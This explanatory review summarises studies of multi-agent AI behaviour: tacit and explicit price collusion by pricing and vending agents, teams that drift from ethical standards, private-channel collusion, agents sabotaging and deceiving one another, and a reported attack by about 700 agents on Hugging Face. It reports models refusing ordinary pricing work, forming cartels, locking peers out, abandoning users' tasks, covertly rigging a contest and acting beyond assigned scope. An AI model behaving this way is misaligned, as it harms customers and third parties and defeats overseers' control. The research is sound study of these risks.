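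Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused the task, once on the grounds that its advice could manipulate prices.

### Prices under two prompts

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each prompt and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Agents given either prompt set prices above the competitive level. P1 agents charged clearly more than P2 agents, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the most a single owner of both firms could earn. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average and earned about 28.6 each, a little more than half of the possible gain over competitive profits.

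P2 states that lower prices sell more, and P1 does not. That difference can't explain the gap in prices, because P1 agents already knew this. When Fish and colleagues asked them before showing them any market data, they said so in all 20 trials. The wording probably changed what the agents paid attention to, since P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and trying out prices, while P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices where they were.

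The difference between the prompts has replicated better than the high prices. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 was too expensive, and P1 again led to higher prices and profits than P2. But about a quarter of the P1 markets did not exceed the competitive price, and the average P2 price fell below it. The finding that both prompts lead to prices above the competitive level therefore doesn't hold for every model.

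### Does fear of a price war keep prices up?

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans for mentions of a price war and found 239. A measure of similarity in meaning placed 221 of these closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of the 221 came from P1 agents. This is only a correlation, since an agent might set a high price for other reasons and mention price wars as an afterthought.

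To test whether the agents' notes affect their prices, researchers rewrote the notes. They reset a finished run to a point early in the market, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent then chose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original ones. In another 4,032 trials, sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038.

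Both versions of the experiment erased the notes, so the difference of almost 0.08 between them must come from the content of the sentences, not from the erasure. This is good evidence that the agents act on what they write about price wars. The effect of 0.039 is small, however. It is less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price, and it covers only the next decision. P1 agents reacted less to the price-war sentences than P2 agents did (0.020 against 0.058), which Fish and colleagues take as a sign that P1 agents already tended to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them.

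### Do the agents punish price cuts?

The theory also requires agents to retaliate, or at least to expect retaliation. Fish and colleagues tested for this with a regression that predicts an agent's price from its own previous price and its rival's. When a P1 agent's rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period, the agent charged about 1 cent less, and roughly half of a change in its price carried over into each following period. Agents given the P2 prompt, which produced lower prices, responded by only about a fifth of a cent, and the change faded faster. This pattern fits a reward-and-punishment scheme, in which an agent answers low prices with low prices and high prices with high ones for several periods.

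But these responses seem too weak to deter price cuts. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.60 and keeps it there. If firm 2 responds as the P1 regression predicts, it ends up at about 1.86, and firm 1 earns about 39 per period, up from 34 before the cut. The regression may understate the threat, because it describes small movements in markets that had mostly settled, and agents might react much more strongly to a cut of 33 cents. But if the regression is right, the agents avoided a punishment that their rivals would hardly have carried out.

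By contrast, the same regression implies that a lasting 10-cent cut by one of Garra's DeepSeek agents would eventually lead the other to cut by more than 9 cents, under either prompt. Yet these agents charged less than the GPT-4 agents. Agents that match each other's prices this closely can keep prices high together, but they can also follow each other to lower prices, so a tendency to retaliate doesn't guarantee high prices.

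Researchers had found reward-and-punishment pricing before language models could set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used the same two-firm market with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each price earns in each situation. The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, to punish a rival that cut its price, and then to return to the high price. They also needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them easily, so it was doubtful that firms would use them. Language models are already trained and reach high prices within 300 periods. Economists still dispute whether Q-learning programs collude or simply stop exploring before they discover that a lower price would earn more (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*), and the same doubt applies to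 language models.

### Changing the market

Fish and colleagues tested whether the high prices depended on details of their market. Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly from period to period, when one firm sold a better product, and when a P1 agent faced a P2 agent. In that last case, the P1 agent charged more than its rival but less than it would have charged against another P1 agent, and the P2 agent earned the higher profit.

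Fish and colleagues also changed P2 to state that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make cutting prices more attractive. Prices barely changed (1.685 against 1.689). The agents wrote about price wars more often than agents given the original P2, perhaps because any mention of the future led them to consider it.

A February 2026 repeat of the P1 experiment used GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, so the agents obtained somewhat less than half of the possible gain. The effect persisted after two years of progress, though GPT-4 had earned more under the same prompt.

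The same design works for auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both value equally, and the higher bidder pays what it bid. In a single auction, competition drives both bids up to the item's full value and leaves no profit. Agents whose prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the value, and each earned 11.5% of it on average. If both had bid next to nothing, each would have earned about 50%. Agents whose prompt pointed out that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6%, so whether the effect appeared in this setting depended on the prompt's wording.

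### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different companies, so Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and ran them on the cheapest models of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned extended reasoning off or set it to the minimum for all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, with a shortened P1 prompt.

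With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows the sellers' profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed in the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Share of possible gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
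| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The all-GPT markets had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most customers buy nothing. This hurt the sellers as well as their customers, so it was not collusion. Someone looking only at profits would have mistaken this for strong competition.

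Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini markets. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 in every run, and in these four runs all of them stayed there. Each then earned about 3.4 per 100 customers, although by the demand formula a single agent that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 49. In their notes, the agents described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Many of the high prices may have lasted because agents started high and later stopped trying lower prices, which is a simpler explanation than fear of retaliation. Claude agents always opened at 2.50, above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods and stayed at whatever level they had reached. After that, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes, far more often than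 the others, but still ended up with low prices. Researchers could test the two explanations by forcing one agent to make a large cut and watching how the others respond.

Lee expected mixed markets to be less collusive, since agents that run on different models should find it harder to predict each other. Mixed markets obtained 31% of the possible gain on average, compared with 40% for markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models are in the market seems to matter more than whether they are mixed. Markets with two Gemini sellers, which open at the highest prices, tended to settle higher than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while a market with one seller of each model came close to competitive prices. Only this last result is reasonably secure, as the others don't remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

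The seller that keeps the price up also earns less than those that follow. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. With prices 6 cents lower, the DeepSeek sellers got 87% of the possible gain, while the Gemini sellers got 59%. Economists had predicted this for human firms in the theory of price leadership, in which the leader holds a high price and its followers take customers by charging just below it.

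GPT also kept other models' prices from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Lee used the cheapest models with almost no reasoning and expects the ranking to change as new models appear.

### How easily high prices break down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and varied one difference between the sellers at a time. They first checked that the agents could price competitively, and in a single-period market the agents came within 5% of the competitive price. In a repeated market, two agents whose prompt set a long horizon for profit ended up 22% above the competitive price, while two agents told to care only about the present ended up almost exactly at it. This is better evidence of tacit collusion than high prices alone, because the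 same model in the same market charged high prices only when both agents had reason to think about future periods.

When a patient agent faced an impatient one, prices were 10% above the competitive level. The 37% threshold would lead us to expect this, because an agent that puts no value on the future benefits from cutting its price, whatever its rival threatens. When one agent saw less of its rival's past prices than the other did, prices were 7% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues explain that an agent can't credibly threaten to punish cuts that it might not notice.

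The agents in Keppo and colleagues' study responded to instructions about patience, but those in Fish and colleagues' study didn't. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and different instructions. Keppo and colleagues changed the period over which the agent should maximise profit, while Fish and colleagues only added a preference for early profit.

When the language model competed against a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive price, depending on whether the program kept learning. When a larger and a smaller version of the same model competed, prices were 21% above the competitive price, almost as high as with two equal versions. The larger version set the price and the smaller one followed.

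Prices eventually fell as the number of sellers grew. With three patient agents, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level but took longer to settle. With four agents they reached 11% above it, and with five, 3%. But in Lee's markets, four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive price, while four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more, close to the figure for DeepSeek-R1. The choice of model may therefore matter more than whether there are three sellers or four.

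Evidence from real markets also suggests that all the sellers need to take part. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not based on language models, so the study supports the general mechanism but not the specific findings here.

### Remedies

Garra compared three ways of bringing prices down, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs with each prompt. The first warns the agents in their instructions that someone is monitoring the market. The second imitates the damages that firms may have to pay when an authority catches them overcharging. In each period, the software converts the average price into a probability of detection, which rises as the price approaches the monopoly level. It multiplies this probability by a running total of each firm's overcharges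 and subtracts the result from the profit that the firm's agent sees. The agents don't know the rule and only notice that high prices earn less than they used to. The third adds another seller, which picks random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47.

| Remedy | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | P1 runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 |
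| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The warning lowered P1 prices somewhat, and expected damages brought them close to the competitive price. With the third seller, both prompts led to prices below the competitive price, which is lower in a three-seller market, at about 1.38. Some of this last effect is ordinary competition from an additional firm, so it doesn't show that the newcomer disrupted a tacit understanding. The difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant under any of the remedies, but with only seven runs per cell, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

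A damages rule like this one would be harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive and monopoly prices from the demand formula, but an authority would have to estimate them, and if its estimates were too low, it would punish firms for competing normally.

Evidence on whether instructions alone can prevent collusion is mixed. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini responded to a prompt to avoid collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. The agents in that experiment competed by choosing how much to produce, which may explain some of the difference in results. Enforcement, which changed the agents' payoffs, worked better than instructions in both comparisons of the two.

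Keppo and colleagues also suggest that authorities should encourage a variety of pricing algorithms and restrict data sharing between competitors. Their experiments support limits on data more clearly than variety. In Lee's markets, a mixture of Gemini and Claude obtained 92% of the possible gain, more than either model alone.

### Beyond a single price

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), as Lee summarises it, two firms run by language models chose how much to produce of two goods, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other could. Without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the good that the other made more cheaply. Some specialisation is efficient and would occur between honest competitors, so the division alone doesn't prove collusion. The division harms customers if they pay more because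 each good has only one seller left.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a language model to rate signs of coordination among agents selling in a market where buyers and sellers continuously post offers. The model read each seller's reasoning and actions in every round. The definition of coordination includes strategies that a seller only considered, so the rating can rise even when prices don't. The rating is a useful measure of what sellers are inclined to do, but only the prices show whether buyers were harmed.

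In other simulations, the agents can talk, and they make explicit deals. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business, and the Arena version puts several agents' machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this later model still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. The decline did not continue with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

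Agreements between the agents often failed in a test that Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

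These tests don't show how common such behaviour would be in a real business, because there were few runs and the agents were told to end up with as much money as possible. They show that the silence in the other experiments is artificial, and that agents may also make explicit agreements when they can. Those agreements were not necessarily more effective, since the silent agents often held their prices for more than a hundred periods.

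### High prices and the law

Economists and lawyers use "collusion" differently. Fish and colleagues take a broad definition of algorithmic collusion from earlier work, which covers supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Agents that see only each other's prices have not made one in any ordinary sense, however high their prices are. The vending agents that emailed each other about a minimum price come much closer, although no human took part in the deal.

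Firms may not know that their software behaves this way. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. A cautious merchant could be reassured by this and use the model with a prompt like P1. An authority that inspected P1 and P2 would find nothing objectionable in either, although GPT-4 sets much higher prices with P1 than with P2.

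American officials have mostly responded with warnings. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior Justice Department official spoke of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". In May 2026 Daniel Glad, then acting head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. He added that "The model did it" is not compliance. The department has also sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal access to data as experimental support for that approach.

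Even if lawmakers extended liability to prices that nobody agreed on, they would still have to decide which firm is responsible. Lee's mixed markets show that this is difficult, because the firm whose agent keeps the price high may earn less than the others, and the firm that profits most may never have raised its price.

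## Does a team of well-behaved agents keep its members' standards?

The pricing agents worked for rival firms, but companies also divide one client's job among several agents. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that with some models such a team produced better business results than a single copy of the model but followed the developer's published standard less closely. This happened even though teammates can catch a bad idea before it reaches the client.

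### One consultant against a consultancy

Shen and colleagues wrote twelve tasks in which the profitable choice conflicts with the ethical one. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan, and each request involves conduct like that punished by US authorities, such as cheating on emissions tests or promoting medicines for unapproved uses. Copies of one model act as the consultancy's managers, specialists and interns. In each round the agents email the colleagues on their contact lists, and at the end a communication director writes the proposal.

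The single agent receives the same request with a list of roles, and must act out the consultants' discussion alone before it writes. This partly answers the objection that team members behave worse only because they are playing a role, since the single agent plays every role. But neither version shows what the agents would do if they believed the client was real.

In the other two tasks, a project manager splits a programming job among coders, who approve one another's work. One team writes a program that recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tend to get more views. The other team's program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

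Shen and colleagues scored the two programs by running them on new data and counting outcomes such as false articles recommended and sepsis cases missed. Language models graded the consultancy's proposals. For business value, they used a rubric from consulting competitions, with headings such as innovation and cost savings. For adherence to the specification, they used eight headings adapted from Claude's constitution, including discrimination, cruelty and dignity. Both rubrics use a scale from 1 to 7.

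With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on adherence than teams, almost half the scale, while the teams scored higher on business value. In the bank task, the client's most profitable borrowers include poorer households and members of minorities who extend their loans and pay late fees. In one published pair of answers, for example, the single agent declined to target these borrowers and proposed clearer fees and financial education, scoring 7 for adherence and 2 for business value. The team proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, steering them towards refinancing every 18 months, and keeping records to defend the practice against regulators. It scored 2.5 for adherence and 5.5 for business value.

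Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal gets the top score for adherence. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap shrank to 2.27 points. Refusals therefore explain only about 22% of the original gap, and the rest comes from proposals that engaged with the request. On a request about painkiller sales, the single agents' proposals averaged 5.16 and the teams' 3.42. Even the single agents didn't fully meet the standard there, so they were only partly well-behaved.

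A model that grades ethics might simply give higher scores to cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by the consequences of carrying them out, without knowing which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38, while the model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Both rated teams lower, but relative to the spread of scores, the gap was half as large for the crowdworkers. Their scores also matched the model's only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The check does not show whether experts in ethics or law would agree with the model.

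### Why a team refuses less often

The transcripts show how agents that would often refuse alone still produce a plan as a team. When an agent declined to take part or raised an ethical concern, its colleagues tended to ignore its emails and then stopped writing to it, while still sending their contributions to agents that cooperated. The communication director therefore heard mainly from agents that had taken part, and wrote the proposal from their contributions.

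A team can go ahead with requests that its members usually refuse, even if no member changes its mind. In a hypothetical team, five advisers each refuse a request 60% of the time, independently of one another, and a director writes a plan if at least one of them contributes. All five refuse only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time, so the team produces a plan 92% of the time. If any adviser could stop the project instead, the team would go ahead only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time. Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, which would move both figures towards a single agent's 40%, but the outcome still depends heavily on how the team handles a refusal.

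This explains the missing refusals better than it explains the rest of the gap. Splitting the work explains some of the rest, because an agent that only has to search the web or project revenues rarely considers whom the plan would hurt. Agents also accommodated each other's unethical proposals by adding a caveat or a note about compliance, so the final text contained both the strategy and the caveat. Single agents given the same task turned to a different strategy.

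### Attempts to close the gap

Shen and colleagues state that having agents review each other's work in simple ways did not close the gap. This may be because the reviewing agents in their software transcripts tended to run the existing tests and approve the change. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a plan that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

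Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy, some with a central hub and some with no leader. These differences had little effect on the scores. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered far more, and adding even a few of them to a well-behaved team lowered adherence without a comparable gain in business value. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 on adherence, compared with about 0.95 for single agents, so adding a second agent was enough to lower the score.

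A better-behaved model helped more, but not on every task. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent work. A newer model could narrow the gap, or it could make single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount and leave the gap as it was. To tell these apart, they fitted

score = β₁ · team + β₂ · newer + β₃ · (team × newer)

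together with a term for each consultancy scenario. Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between team and single agent is β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. The table shows both gaps, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Adherence gap, Opus 4.1 | Adherence gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
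|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model nearly removed the gap, along with the team's business advantage. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more cautious, by 0.213 on the adherence scale, and the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model can therefore carry over to a team, but the single agent's scores gave no way to predict in which tasks it would.

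Results from other models are mixed. Shen and colleagues report large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, although their detailed results show lower adherence most clearly when prompts told agents to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence both alone and in a team. Agents running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams mostly did worse at business than single agents. Grading the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification changed little, as differences appeared in only some scenarios.

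The software tasks are a useful check because no model graded them, but in the sepsis task, single agents may have missed fewer cases partly because they explored less, and not because they gave more weight to patients' safety. Many single agents wrote a program that queries a language model about each patient without giving it any examples. With Opus 4.5, such programs tended to treat everyone, which is expensive but misses nobody. Teams tried more methods and found cheaper policies that missed more cases. The news task is better evidence of a difference in standards, because most single agents added explicit safeguards against unreliable articles, while most teams left them out.

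Shen and colleagues deliberately claim only that there are realistic situations in which a model keeps to its specification when it works alone but not in an organisation. They designed the tasks so that business and ethics would conflict, so the results don't show how often a team would go wrong in ordinary work. They also compared the team with one agent, not with several agents doing the same jobs without exchanging emails, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the division into roles and how much from what the agents said to each other.

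### The same agents in a different order

A team's decision can change even when its members, their prompts and the case stay the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, passed invented credit applications along a chain of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote, and the last decides whether to approve the loan. They tested all 24 possible orders of the four roles.

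With small models, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order in which the agents spoke, so at least 28 of every 100 applicants would get a loan under one order but not another. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did, although the last speaker made the decision. With models of 70 billion parameters, the rates still varied by 14 percentage points. Bajaj and colleagues give wider ranges elsewhere in the paper, 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

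A few words from an early agent can affect the final decision. When an earlier agent called a figure slightly high but acceptable, risk managers later in the chain tended to treat this as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that such effects grow stronger as models become more capable. Their evidence is that agents on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors, while agents on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. But four copies of a strong model might agree this often without reading each other's opinions. A sharper test is whether the 24 speaking orders produce only four approval rates, one for each opening role, as they should if later agents simply follow the first. Both sets of ranges also suggest the opposite of what Bajaj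 and colleagues argue, since speaking order changed the approval rate less with large models than with small ones.

The designer can remove the speaking order by having the agents judge each application separately and another agent combine their votes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this arrangement approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. It treated different groups of applicants almost equally, but only because nearly everyone got a loan. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same arrangement approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety is determined by the arrangement of the agents, not the size of the model, but here the system was useful only with the larger model. All the models they tested date from 2024, so we don't know how strong the order effect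 is today.

### A private channel for two

The consultancy's members all worked for the same goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested whether two members of a cooperative team would start to favour themselves if they could talk in private. In one task, each agent in a software team claims one job from a list. The team scores more for finishing more jobs and more important ones, and less when members take unsuitable work or two of them claim the same job. The agents first talk on a channel that everyone can read. In the test version, two agents chosen at random also share a private channel. Nothing in their instructions suggests that they should use it against anyone.

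Nakamura and colleagues measure whether the two agents with the private channel gained an advantage. They first calculate each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have earned given what the others did, minus the reward it did earn. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. Suppose the best available reward is 9 for everyone. If the pair earn 8 each and the others earn 6 each, the regrets are 1 and 3, and the pair's advantage is 2. Separately, a language model rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

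Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the agents may have gained nothing. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and 19 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. The private channel therefore changed how the agents talked, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed their actions.

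Even the change in talk is hard to interpret. In one published message, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and why, and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which most people would call good teamwork. On one of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point need not indicate a plot. The rating rose by a full point or more in only 2 of the 19 models. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the rating model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel to talk on.

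One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in actions. When Nakamura and colleagues reran it with 50 random starting points instead of 10, its pairs gained an advantage of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they had chosen this model because it stood out in the first round, which makes a chance result more likely, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

When the instructions did tell the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the ratings rose by at least a point in 15 of 19 models, and the pair's advantage rose in 15. Some pairs planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't benefit them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Success depended partly on who was in the pair. In a simulated hospital network, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aim, while pairs of department heads often couldn't do much. Monitoring the private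 channel and checking agents' claims before others relied on them both reduced collusion significantly.

### Agents that organise themselves

In these studies, the researchers assigned the roles and decided who could talk to whom. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes groups of Claude agents that mostly had to organise themselves.

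Working together sometimes helped. The researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. With a model called Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were outside the code that the separate agents searched, and within that code the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so using both would have found more flaws than either alone.

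Cooperation was harder when agents depended on each other's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, both older models, but few of these made it into the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. None of the games was any good. As in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, the group's structure made little difference, whether the prompt appointed a chief executive, assigned roles or left the agents to form their own teams.

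Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment, without any pressure to conform. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Matching names are harmless, but matching choices can overload a shared system. When agents had to run jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and couldn't coordinate, they sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This is the overload from the opening example, with real agents. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's public prices to the penny when they had none.

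A team also has to use what its members know. Anthropic tested this with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B, and each also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Every agent sees three points for A and two for B, but together they know five points for B. To choose well, each agent has to mention what only it knows, and the others have to take it seriously. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An ethical concern that only some members have noticed may fail to reach a team's final report in the same way.

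Agents also should not trust everything their colleagues tell them. In another test, an agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Making agents more trusting would improve their results on the hidden-profile test but worsen them on this one, so a general instruction to be more or less sceptical can't fix both.

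The clearest misbehaviour came from agents with conflicting orders. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies all soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the machine, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. A test of a single agent would have missed this, because it would have had no other agents to fight.

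How these conflicts ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. The winner had thought privately about how to propose a test that looked neutral but favoured its own language. These agents protected the shared server better than the others did, but two of the three failed to follow their users' instructions.

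### A real incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately came into contact, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, and some risked failing that task to gather information for the others. There is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks before they found one another, and nobody has shown that the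 rest would have behaved well alone, so the incident doesn't show that contact with others corrupted well-behaved agents.

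## Can the group's behaviour be predicted from one agent?

Investigators worked out what the agents had done to Hugging Face only after the attack. Operators of large groups of agents would rather predict such behaviour, and testing one agent costs far less than running a thousand. Researchers disagree about how much such a test can reveal. Some think group effects are new properties of the group, so tests of single agents must miss them. The naming game seems to support this view, since populations agreed on a letter that single agents had not preferred at first.

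On the other view, group effects follow from how each agent responds to the others, so a tester can measure that response on one agent by showing it what its peers do. The naming game also supports this view, because single agents favoured that letter once they saw certain records of earlier rounds. De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curve P(m) on one agent at a time, and it showed which opinions a whole population could get stuck on. The pricing agents' worries about price wars also appeared in each agent's own notes.

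### How far a post spreads

In most of the successful predictions, every agent could meet or see every other, so they all faced much the same situation. Baumann and Starnini tested a harder case, in which agents have different numbers of contacts. They placed 1,000 agents on a social network, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. A few agents, the seeds, start by sharing a political post, such as one saying everybody should have the right to own a gun. Once any of an agent's contacts has shared the post, the agent is told how many have done so and decides whether to share it too. An agent that declines is asked again whenever another contact shares. Agents cannot undo a share, and the cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

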